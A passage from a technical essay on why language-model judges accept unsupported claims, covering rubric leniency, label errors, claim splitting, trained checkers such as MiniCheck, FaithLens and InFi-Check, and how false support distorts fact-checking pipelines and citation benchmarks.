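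Labels made by models can distort a score more than labels made by careless people. Chen and colleagues built the TRIVIA+ benchmark from 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions about supplied documents, some very long. Eighteen trained annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence, with up to six votes on each. The work was hard. By the end of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and agreement on the final data was moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46).

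They then scored the same judges against several versions of the test labels. A judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 for detecting flawed answers when scored against the human labels. Against labels from a language model, its F1 was 0.93, although those labels matched the human ones only 75% of the time. The judge's prompt was an extended version of the one used to produce the labels, so the two made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a correct answer. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the judge's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.61.

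A wrong label therefore lowers a judge's score only if the judge doesn't make the same error. This matters for plausible additions because people and models both tend to overlook them. If the labeller and the judge both accept "medical", the judge's measured false support rate falls.

### What different rubrics count as support

Some disagreements about labels come from the rules that judges and annotators follow. The most lenient of the published rubrics compared here is a grading prompt in Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *From Evidence to Judgment*, which tests how models answer questions from conflicting search results. In the prompt, Mishra and colleagues list seven ways a document can support a claim, state that missing modifiers do not disqualify a document, and instruct the judge to "bias toward inclusion when in doubt". They acknowledge that the resulting scores are an upper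 bound on strict grounding. They used a much stricter rule for the facts that their annotators extracted from each document, requiring that a quotation from the document entail the fact.

Other rubrics fall in between. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate conversations for testing judges and check each against its source document. Their prompt counts "reasonable inferences or synthesis" as grounded but excludes invented details. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) check what an assistant stores about its users. They judge support "by corroboration, not verbatim entailment", so even a plausible claim needs an explicit statement or several independent signals.

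The next table applies these rules to the premise "Maria flew to Oslo on Monday for a conference".

| Rubric | "Maria flew to Oslo for a medical conference" | "Maria attended a conference in Oslo" |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, grading prompt | supported | supported |
| Seo and colleagues, prompt without examples | unsupported | probably supported |
| Tang and colleagues | unsupported | probably supported |
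| Owolabi and colleagues | unsupported | probably unsupported |
| Seo and colleagues, prompt with examples | unsupported | unsupported |
| Mishra and colleagues, rule for extracted facts | unsupported | unsupported |

The claim about the medical conference counts as supported under Mishra and colleagues' grading prompt, but as unsupported under every other standard, including their own annotation rule. People can reasonably disagree about whether Maria attended, but a rubric that lets a judge ignore the word "medical" doesn't count accepting that unsupported detail as an error. A low false support rate under that rubric is therefore little evidence that the judge is reliable.

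Two judges can apply the same rubric differently. Owolabi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 apply their rubric to the same 954 statements about invented users. The judges accepted similar shares of most kinds of statement, 95.9% and 96.3%. On the 194 statements about a user's values, Gemini accepted 84.0% and GPT-5 62.4%, a gap of 21.6 points (95% interval 13.8 to 29.5). The rubric included a warning that enjoying something does not show that a person values a principle behind it, and GPT-5 apparently applied that warning more strictly. There are no human labels to show which judge was right.

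### A test protocol

A test of false support should start with a written standard so that the labels have a clear meaning. The standard should say whether a judgement may rely on ordinary assumptions and include borderline examples, such as Maria's attendance. The annotators and the judge should receive the same text. At least two people should then label each item without seeing a model's answer. If they still disagree about an item after discussion, it belongs in a separate set, where the tester can report how many items the judge accepts without counting acceptance or rejection as an error. The tester should recheck the labels that models dispute, as well as a random sample of the others to find mistakes that people and models share.

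The labels should distinguish neutral from contradiction, even if the judge answers only "supported" or "unsupported". The neutral items should include additions that are true, additions that are false, and additions about invented people, whom no model can have learned about in training. Most neutral items should closely copy the source's wording. Marie Curie's trip provides a small set of such items.

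| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Curie travelled to Brussels in 1911 for a conference. | She went there for a physics conference. | neutral (true addition) |
| Curie travelled to Brussels in 1911 for a conference. | She went there for a chemistry conference. | neutral (false addition) |
| Curie travelled to Brussels in 1911 for a physics conference. | She went there for a physics conference. | entailment |
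| Curie travelled to Brussels in 1911 for a conference. | She never went to Brussels. | contradiction |

The first and third rows are a minimal pair, in which one word of the premise changes the right answer. A judge should get credit for a pair only if it accepts the supported version and rejects the unsupported one. A judge that accepts everything gets half of the individual items right but none of the pairs. Comparing the first two rows shows whether a judge is more likely to accept a claim when it is true, as GPT-4o was on news summaries.

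The tester should also query each hypothesis alone, in a separate session, to find the attested ones, as McKenna and colleagues did. The report should then give one false support rate for the attested hypotheses and another for the rest. If those rates are, for example, 40% and 10%, the overall rate is a poor guide to how the judge would do on a company's private documents.

The report should give the false support rate for neutral items, the same rate for contradictions, and the over-rejection rate, with the number of items behind each. Anyone who wants d′ or the threshold can calculate them from these. Each rate also needs an interval, because unsupported items are often few. For an observed rate p on n items, the Wilson interval is

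[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Judge A accepted 20 of 50 unsupported claims, so its interval runs from 28% to 54%, and judge B's 2 of 50 gives 1% to 13%. With 200 acceptances out of 500, the interval would narrow to between 36% and 44%. A judge that accepts none of 50 could still have a true rate of about 7%.

These intervals assume that the items are independent, which is false if many claims come from the same document. In that case the tester should resample whole documents, just as Owolabi and colleagues resampled whole invented users. They also found that Gemini changed 4.7% of its verdicts when it judged the same inputs again, even at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable. The tester should therefore run both judges several times on the same items before relying on a difference of a few points between them.

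## Methods that make judges stricter, and what they cost

A stricter threshold makes a judge reject more supported claims as well as more unsupported ones, so a useful method has to make the judge better at telling the two apart. Several remedies described earlier fell short of this. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether statements were true barely changed its answers, and retrieval gave GPT-4o only modest gains on true additions. A logic solver reduced false support on contracts but made most models reject many more supported hypotheses.

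### Splitting a claim into parts

Splitting is meant for a judge that matches most of a claim to its source and misses the remaining word. A model first rewrites the claim as a list of short statements, often called atomic facts. The judge checks each one against the source, and the claim counts as supported only if every statement does. For example, "Curie went to Brussels in 1911 for a physics conference" becomes:

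1. Curie went to Brussels.
2. She went there in 1911.
3. She went there for a conference.
4. The conference was about physics.

If the premise is that Curie travelled to Brussels in 1911 for a conference, it supports the first three statements but not the fourth. The fourth contains little except the added claim, so overlap with the premise no longer hides it. But a judge that memorized facts about the conference during training can still accept the fourth statement because of them, so splitting doesn't remove attestation bias.

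*NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) applied the method to SNLI's photograph captions. One caption describes two young men climbing a tree, and the hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing it to get down their Frisbee. Llama 3 8B split the hypothesis into eight statements. The caption supports the three about two people climbing a tree, but leaves open whether they are brothers, whether they have a purpose and whether a Frisbee is involved. The eighth statement, "The thing people are trying to get is down", is nonsense because the model misread "get down".

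Srikanth and Rudinger then compared two ways of labelling 1,000 SNLI pairs. Six models judged each hypothesis as a whole. They also judged its parts separately, and a fixed rule combined those judgements into an overall label. All six models were less accurate with the second method. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.9%, and Llama 3 70B's from 87.7% to 84.8%. Srikanth and Rudinger don't break these accuracies down by type of error, so the effect on false support is unknown.

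Comparing a model's answers for the whole hypothesis with its answers for the parts is still useful, because a person could review just the cases where they conflict. When GPT-4o labelled a whole hypothesis as entailed, it rejected at least one of the parts 11% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 30% of the time. In some of these cases the model must have missed an unsupported addition when it judged the whole hypothesis, and in others it must have wrongly rejected a supported part.

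Splitting a claim into statements and checking each one can be expected to make a judge reject more supported claims. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported statements, its errors are independent, and one rejected statement is enough to reject the claim, it will reject 11% (1 − 0.97⁴) of supported claims with four statements and 22% of those with eight. Researchers also disagree on how finely to split claims. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 statements per biography and another produced 32.9. It gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could stay whole or become three statements.

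Splitting can also create false support. Suppose a source reports that Maria visited Oslo in March and attended a conference in Bergen in May, and the claim is that she attended a conference in Oslo. The source supports both "Maria attended a conference" and "Maria was in Oslo", but not the claim. In logical notation, with e standing for an event:

∃e [Conference(e) ∧ InOslo(e)] entails ∃e Conference(e) ∧ ∃e InOslo(e), but not the reverse.

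The claim requires one event with both properties, but the parts could be true of two different events. "The conference that Maria attended was in Oslo" would keep the connection, but longer parts again make it easier to miss an unsupported addition. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this failure as recurring. The splitting model left complex claims whole, and the system accepted them on partial evidence.

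The widest test of splitting claims with recent judges found almost no benefit. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang et al., 2025) used GPT-4.1 to split the claims in 12 datasets and ran ten judges on the results. Average macro-F1 changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points, and the only judge that did worse was GPT-5.2, the strongest general model in the test. Splitting multiplied both the time and the cost of checking by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the benefit varied with the judge and the length of the text. Splitting could still have reduced false support, with a rise in over-rejection cancelling out the gain in the overall scores. For now, the better reason to split a claim is to show a user which detail lacks support.

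### Telling the judge what to do about missing evidence

A prompt can also contain a rule for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, then checked claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia and selected websites.

Their prompt offers the judge three verdicts. "Supported" means that the evidence states the claim or that the claim follows directly from it. "Refuted" requires a statement in the evidence that contradicts the claim. "Insufficient" covers evidence that is silent or addresses the claim only partially. The prompt stresses that silence never refutes a claim, and gives three worked examples:

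| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The school was founded in 1920. | It was founded in 1850. | refuted |
| The school was founded in 1920. | It is in Paris and offers art programs. | insufficient |
| The Bauhaus influenced the curriculum. | No mention of the Bauhaus or of influences on the curriculum. | insufficient |

As a further safeguard, a program changes "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

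This rule stops the judge from labelling a claim "refuted" when the evidence doesn't address it. That error is different from false support, because a two-label test counts both "refuted" and "insufficient" as unsupported, and moving a claim from one to the other doesn't change the false support rate. Saeed and Razniewski cared about the distinction because they wanted to separate false claims from ones that nobody could check. In a sample of GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge labelled 1.2% of claims "refuted" and 30.5% "insufficient".

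The instruction about partially addressed claims is relevant to false support, but none of the examples illustrates it. A fourth example could pair the claim "The school offers degrees in art" with evidence that the school offers art programs. The verdict would be "insufficient", since a program need not lead to a degree. Saeed and Razniewski did not test the judge without their rules, so the rules' effect on either error rate is unknown.

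Their human audit suggests that much false support remained. An annotator reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind and agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" ones, so about 4 of the 33 were wrong. The judge labelled 68.4% of all claims in the sample as supported. If 12% of those verdicts were wrong, it wrongly accepted about 8% of all claims and correctly rejected about 30%. Its false support rate, the share of unsupported claims it accepted, was therefore roughly a fifth, though with so few items it could be anywhere from 10% to nearly 40%. The audit figures are also inconsistent, because they imply that the annotator agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts but include only 24 claims that the annotator considered refuted.

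### Asking the same question about other names

Liu and colleagues make use of attestation bias, the pull of remembered facts, in a three-step procedure called explicit inductive inference:

1. The model names the type of each thing in the premise, such as "company".
2. It lists other things of the same types for which it believes the premise is true, usually about ten pairs.
3. It judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis for each new pair, and the average probability of "entailment" becomes the score.

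In the earlier pair, the premise was "Google owns YouTube" and the remembered but unsupported hypothesis was "Google bought YouTube". If the second step produces "Volkswagen owns Bentley" and "Toyota owns Lexus", the average falls, because Volkswagen bought Bentley but Toyota created Lexus itself, so memory counts against the hypothesis "Toyota bought Lexus".

If a premise entails a hypothesis, the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, so memory gives the right answer each time. But finding the hypothesis true in ten examples doesn't prove entailment, because all ten can fit a rule that fails elsewhere. The types keep the meaning of the words stable. For example, "kills" implies "is a cure for" when a medicine kills a disease, but not when a person kills an animal.

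Liu and colleagues tested the procedure on the directional Levy/Holt pairs, using normalised AUC, on which 0 means chance.

| Normalised AUC (%) | All pairs | Memory agrees with label | Memory opposes label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original names | 23.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, other names | 35.5 | 56.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, original names | 36.7 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, other names | 50.9 | 69.6 | 23.8 |

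Both models improved overall, and their performance rose from useless to poor on pairs where memory contradicts the label. But they lost 26 and 11 points on pairs where memory agrees with the label, presumably because some of their earlier correct answers came from memory. AUC summarises performance across all cut-offs, so the effect on false support and over-rejection at any particular cut-off is unknown.

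The procedure takes about a dozen model calls instead of one, although even with a single replacement pair it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score to 31.2 and Llama 3's to 41.9. The procedure also strengthened the models' bias towards common predicates, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its choice of well-known names.

The method would be hard to use on a news article, because the test sentences each contain only one predicate and two names. Even with the sentence about Curie, the result would depend on how the model classed her in the first step. If it classed her as a physicist, most of the people it listed would have gone to physics conferences, and the word "physics" would look entailed. Classing her as a scientist would make it easier to see that "physics" had been added.

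### Training on documents with a missing fact

Splitting, prompt rules and changed names all leave the judge unchanged. Developers can instead train a small model as the judge, using examples in which a claim is plausible, and perhaps true, but the source lacks one of the facts needed to support it.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced two ways of making such examples. The first starts with a human-written claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes a document that contains all the sentences and so supports the claim, and other documents that each leave one sentence out. The second starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time, relabelling the facts in the summary after each deletion.

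For Curie, the two sentences could be "Curie went to Brussels for the first Solvay conference" and "The first Solvay conference was about physics". Without the second sentence, the claim that she went to a physics conference is still true, but the document no longer supports it. A model that answers from memory will get this example wrong, so training on such examples should make it rely less on memory.

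The procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, the dataset written to fool strong models. Their best model, a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5, matched GPT-4 on the LLM-AggreFact collection without splitting claims first, at 1/400 of the cost.

The method may lose its most valuable examples. In the first procedure, GPT-4 checks that the fact lacks support once a sentence is removed, and the researchers keep only the examples that pass. If GPT-4 remembers what the first Solvay conference was about and wrongly finds support, they discard the example. In the second procedure, the same mistake would put a wrong "supported" label into the training data.

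It isn't clear how much the training contributed to the error rates of MiniCheck-7B, the later version that Seo and colleagues ranked, because there are no matching figures for the model before training.

### FaithLens

Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, a checker built from Llama 3.1 8B, to explain its verdicts. For the first stage of training, they took 35,554 examples from MiniCheck's public data and ANLI, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write its reasoning, an explanation and a label for each. They discarded 14,258 examples because DeepSeek's label disagreed with the dataset's. They also removed explanations that didn't make the correct label more likely, and examples that didn't help with a varied set of other cases, leaving 11,929 examples in all.

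The second stage trained FaithLens on 16,714 harder examples using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that earn rewards. FaithLens earned one point for the right label, one if its explanation led an untrained Llama 3.1 8B to the right label, and one for correct formatting. It lost as much reward for accepting an unsupported claim as for rejecting a supported one, so the rewards don't favour strictness.

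Discarding the examples that DeepSeek got wrong has the same drawback as GPT-4's check in MiniCheck, because it removes any addition that DeepSeek misjudged from the first stage. But keeping those examples would have trained the model on wrong explanations, and average macro-F1 fell from 86.4 to 83.5 when the researchers left out this filter.

FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 over 12 datasets with corrected labels, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 82.1 for o3, 80.7 for MiniCheck-7B and 56.3 for the untrained Llama. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but it is much cheaper to run. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Si and colleagues report only macro-F1, so the effect on false support is unknown.

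### InFi-Check

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained checkers to name the type of error. They started with news and encyclopedia articles and had models write a summary of each, rewriting any sentence that the article didn't fully support. Other prompts then introduced one error at a time, using nine strategies that cover six types:

- a wrong predicate, including forecasts turned into facts ("The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew")
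- a wrong person, place or thing
- a wrong circumstance, such as a date
- a pronoun or description that refers to the wrong thing
- a wrong link between events, such as a reversed order
- an added detail that the article doesn't contain

The first type covers one form of reading a report as fact, and the last is the addition that judges often miss. Bai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on 15,660 examples. The resulting checkers go through a summary sentence by sentence, quote the evidence, name any error, explain it and correct it.

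The test set has 519 summaries, 252 of them without errors. Both error rates can be calculated from the published counts of each judge's answers, which exclude answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The three general models had one worked example in their prompts.

| Judge | False support, all error types (%) | Added details accepted | Over-rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6 | 0 of 37 | 4.8 |
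| GPT-4o | 10.6 | 0 of 38 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 7.6 | 0 of 33 | 12.0 |
| InFi-Checker, Llama | 1.1 | 0 of 38 | 10.0 |
| InFi-Checker, Qwen | 0.7 | 0 of 38 | 11.9 |

The trained checkers accepted far fewer flawed summaries than GPT-4o and rejected slightly more good ones. The Llama checker's d′ is about 3.6, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4o, so on this test it is both stricter and better at telling good summaries from flawed ones. Bai and colleagues found that many of the Llama checker's false alarms involved acceptable shortening, such as naming one exhibit instead of a museum's whole list.

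None of the improvement comes from catching added details, because no judge in the table accepted any. The additions were probably too easy to spot. In one example, the altered summary describes a man as "a renowned swordsman known for his exceptional skill in battle", none of which is in the article. GPT-4o's perfect score on added details also fits its earlier results on news summaries, where it was lenient mainly towards true additions. Most of its mistakes on this test involved wrong links between events.

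Results on other data are less impressive. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the errors, the Llama checker and GPT-4o both identified 89.5% of the additions correctly. The two checkers lost their advantage on FRANK, a set of real machine-written summaries with human labels. They correctly labelled only 9.5% and 10.5% of the additions, compared with 14.2% for GPT-4o and 18.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These four figures are low partly because many of the summaries contain several errors and a model tends to name only one.

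The Qwen checker did better than GPT-4o on FRANK overall, with a balanced accuracy of 80.8% against 76.7%. It correctly accepted 80.1% of the error-free summaries, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4o. If both results cover roughly the same summaries, its whole advantage came from rejecting fewer error-free ones, and its false support rate was slightly higher than GPT-4o's. A checker that is stricter on its own test can evidently be more lenient elsewhere. On six other benchmarks it averaged a macro-F1 of 83.7, compared with 85.9 for GPT-5, but the effect on false support there is unknown.

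The checkers' training data may have contributed to this, because some of it was mislabelled. Three models had voted on whether the evidence supported each sentence, but a human review of 100 examples still found 11 with a summary sentence labelled "supported" that conflicted with the article.

### How the methods compare

The gains below come from different tests and can't be ranked against one another.

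| Method | Cause addressed | Measured gain | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting claims | Overlap that hides an addition | −0.2 to +0.5 points of macro-F1; effect on false support unknown | Two to four times the checking; risk of over-rejection grows with the number of parts | Parts lose their connections, or an addition stays inside a larger part |
| "Insufficient" rule | Silence taken as refutation, which is not false support | No comparison without the rule | A longer prompt | No worked example of a partly supported claim |
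| Asking about other names | Remembered facts | 12 and 14 points of normalised AUC; effect on false support unknown | About a dozen calls; worse results where memory is right | Suits only short sentences; increases frequency bias |
| MiniCheck | Missed parts of a claim; facts missing from the source | Matches GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost; effect on false support unknown | Synthetic training data; 22% over-rejection in the 7B version | May lose the examples that fool GPT-4 |
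| FaithLens | The same as MiniCheck | Matches GPT-5.2 at under 1% of the price; effect on false support unknown | Two stages of training; effect on over-rejection unknown | First stage drops examples that fool DeepSeek |
| InFi-Check | Six types of error, including additions and forecasts read as facts | About 1% false support on its own test, against 8–14% for general models | 10–12% over-rejection on that test | No advantage on additions in real summaries |

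## What the failure means for checking facts with models

In fact-checking, a judge is usually one step in a pipeline that breaks a text into claims, finds evidence for each one, asks the judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and turns the answers into a verdict. An error at any step can lead the pipeline to accept an unsupported claim. These mistakes are hard to notice because people look at the claims a pipeline rejects and rarely at the ones it passes.

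### Where false support enters a pipeline

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for checking answers that cite their sources. One model extracts the claims that have a citation. Another plans up to five web searches per claim, with five results each, and opens a few of the pages in full, including PDFs. An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are, keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5 mini then judges whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the whole claim. The claim fails if either answer is no.

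Suppose an answer says that Curie went to Brussels in 1911 for a physics conference, and cites a biography that mentions only a conference. If the extraction step shortens the claim to "Curie went to Brussels in 1911 for a conference", the judge will correctly accept it, and the word "physics" stays in the answer unchecked. Fan and colleagues compared their extractor with two people on ten answers, and it missed none of the claims the people found. But they counted only whole claims and did not measure whether the extracted claims had lost details. The extractor also skips every claim without a citation.

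The search may then find a different page that says the conference was about physics. That page supports the claim, but the biography still doesn't, so the citation is still bad. Retrieving more passages also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly finds support in 5% of irrelevant passages, its errors are independent, and one supporting passage is enough, it will accept 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) of unsupported claims after reading eight such passages.

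The pipeline may end by showing a tick beside the citation or reporting that 95% of the claims have support. If there is a reviewer, they see only the rejected claims. Only a reader who opens the biography can find that "physics" isn't in it, and the tick gives readers less reason to open it.

### How a wrong judge reports the right error rate

Suppose a pipeline checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. The judge has a false support rate of 40% and an over-rejection rate of 5%.

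| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Unsupported** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Total** | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 10.5% of the claims as unsupported, which is close to the true 10% only because its errors happen to nearly cancel out. It misses 40 of the 100 unsupported claims, and 45 of the 105 claims it flags are supported. Of the 895 claims it passes, 40 (4.5%) are unsupported.

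With a different batch, the same judge's estimate of the share of unsupported claims would be far from the true figure. If 20 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the judge would flag 12 of them and 49 supported ones, giving an estimate of 6.1% instead of 2%. If 300 were unsupported, it would flag 180 of them and 35 supported ones, giving an estimate of 21.5% instead of 30%.

The error can be corrected if both of the judge's error rates are known. Call the share of unsupported claims that it flags the detection rate, which is 100% minus the false support rate. The false alarm rate is another name for the over-rejection rate. The flagged claims come from both groups:

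flagged share = detection rate × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.105 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10, the correct answer. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

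The formula is unreliable when the judge's detection rate is close to its false alarm rate. Such a judge flags good and bad claims about equally often, so its flags carry almost no information. The formula divides by the difference between the two rates, and a difference near zero turns small errors into large ones. The estimated share of bad claims can also be negative, for example if the judge flags 3% of a batch but its false alarm rate is supposed to be 5%. In that case, either the batch is unusual by chance or the false alarm rate is wrong for these claims.

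A more common problem is that the error rates were measured on different material. Suppose the judge detects 60% of unsupported claims in the test set but only 30% in the new batch, because more of the new batch's unsupported additions are true. If 100 of the batch's 1,000 claims are unsupported, the judge would flag 7.5% of the batch, and the formula would change that to 4.5%, which is further from the true rate of 10%.

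The rates are also uncertain. If the tester measured them on 50 unsupported and 150 supported claims, the 95% interval for the true share of unsupported claims in the example runs from about 3% to 17%. Most of that width comes from the false alarm rate, because it applies to 90% of the claims. Measuring that rate on 1,000 supported claims would narrow the interval to about 5% to 15%. Even a perfect estimate of the share wouldn't identify the 40 unsupported claims that the judge passed.

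### Two judges on the same answers

An audit of Reddit Answers shows what happens when a judge's error rates on the material being checked are unknown. Reddit Answers is a search feature that finds Reddit comments and combines them into one answer with quotations. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) split its answers into single claims and checked 2,000 of them, half from questions typical of large communities and half from questions typical of small ones. They compared each claim with three sets of comments: those quoted in the answer, those listed as sources but not quoted, and the eight most similar comments retrieved but not shown.

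MiniCheck-7B, the small trained checker, found no support in any of the three sets for 28.8% of the claims. GPT-4o mini found none for 11.0%. The two models agreed moderately on the quoted comments (kappa 0.42), but close to chance on the comments the answer didn't show (0.09). Both found no support for the same 8.7% of the claims, and at least one found none for 31.1%.

These figures don't show which judge is right. Goyal and colleagues reasonably treat the 8.7% as a cautious sign that some claims lack support. But the true share of unsupported claims could be lower than 8.7%, because both judges could wrongly flag the same claim, or higher than 31.1%, because both could miss the same plausible but unsupported addition.

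The prevalence correction does not settle the true share of unsupported claims either. Goyal and colleagues cite a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck on a standard benchmark. This implies that its detection rate is about 55 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate, but it does not determine either rate. If the false alarm rate were zero, the true share of unsupported claims would be 53%. If it were 28.8%, every flag could be a false alarm and the true share would be zero. The error rates implied by Seo and colleagues' corrected benchmark, 15% false support and 22% over-rejection, give an estimate of 11%. This matches GPT-4o mini's figure, but the match is weak evidence for either figure, because the error rates come from other texts, checking three sets of comments changes them, and GPT-4o mini's own figure would need correcting too.

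Both judges flagged the highest share of claims in answers about finance, 37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for GPT-4o mini. Goyal and colleagues suggest that such differences between subjects may be more reliable than the overall rates. But both judges would also show this pattern if financial claims were simply harder for them to check.

### Real sources, unsupported details

In some kinds of writing, half of the claims are unsupported. If that were true of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, 30% of the claims the judge passed would be unsupported, instead of 4.5%.

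Fan and colleagues built their pipeline for HalluHard, a benchmark with 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model adds two follow-up questions to each. Outside programming, the tested models must cite a source for their factual claims, and the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer. In one example, a model's answer correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but includes the false claim that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

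The table gives results for research questions. The last column is the total failure rate minus the share of claims with a bad reference.

| % of claims | Source missing or wrongly identified | Real source, content not fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 22.6 |

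Web search removed most of the bad references for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It halved the unsupported details attached to real sources for Claude, but hardly changed them for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that it couldn't open, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. A pipeline that only checks that a citation exists would have passed nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims even though their sources didn't fully support them.

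These figures depend on a strict judge that fails a claim if any part lacks support. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human labels about content 87.9% of the time, while the two human checkers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Its mistakes included being too strict and too lenient. It rejected a claim about a psychology book because the claim included sample questions for teachers that weren't in the book, though the human checkers accepted them as illustrations. In a legal claim, it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that one human checker considered an extrapolation from the legal judgment. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

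A more recent study of medical answers shows that exact quotations don't solve the problem. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 questions and the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked that the quotations were in the guidelines, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether they supported the claims.

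Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Of the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5 quoted a source for but did not fully support, 347 contained what Zhang and colleagues call an unsupported addition. One was that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covers the aspirin, the dose and the reason, but not the week. A clinician who sees the quotation beside the claim could easily assume that the week is confirmed too.

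Most of these additions probably had support in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched those sections, it found passages for enough of the missing details to raise the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher figure may be too high, because the program confirmed only that the new passages were real, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone judged whether they supplied the missing details. The original instructions also asked for a short quotation. When the researchers asked for one that supported every point of the claim, the share for Claude Opus 5 rose to 54.0%.

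The judge was fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of its cases without seeing its answers, and both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. They thought it was too strict on four or five of the 30 claims it called partly supported. But the results depended on which model was the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims fully supported, while GPT-5 mini found 67.6% and Grok 4.3 only 53.6%.

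### Larger models, more judges and the option to abstain

An obvious way to try to improve a weak judge is to use more computation. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared three ways of doing this on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence gathered by annotators. Every procedure used the same evidence for a given claim, mixed with passages written for other claims, so differences in searching could not affect the results. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

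One option was to use a larger model. Another was to ask the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take the majority verdict. The third was a "Tribunal", in which two models quote evidence for or against the claim, a program checks that the quotations are real, and an auditor decides what each quotation establishes without being told what it was meant to show. The Tribunal gives a verdict only if the auditor's reading of a quotation matches what it was meant to show, and otherwise abstains.

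| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 3,824 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of Qwen 3.5 9B models | 164 | 17,244 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict where it gave one | 195 | about 21,000 |

The larger model did worse because it was stricter. It accepted 44 of the 105 supported claims, while the smaller one accepted 72, so their over-rejection rates were 58% and 31%. One claim named two men who had received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, and the larger one answered that there was not enough information. The larger model was right under the strict definition, but its answer was scored as an error.

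That result shows that somebody choosing a judge can't assume the larger model will score better under the standard they use. It doesn't establish a general rule about size, because the researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller model, compressed all the models to save memory and switched off their reasoning.

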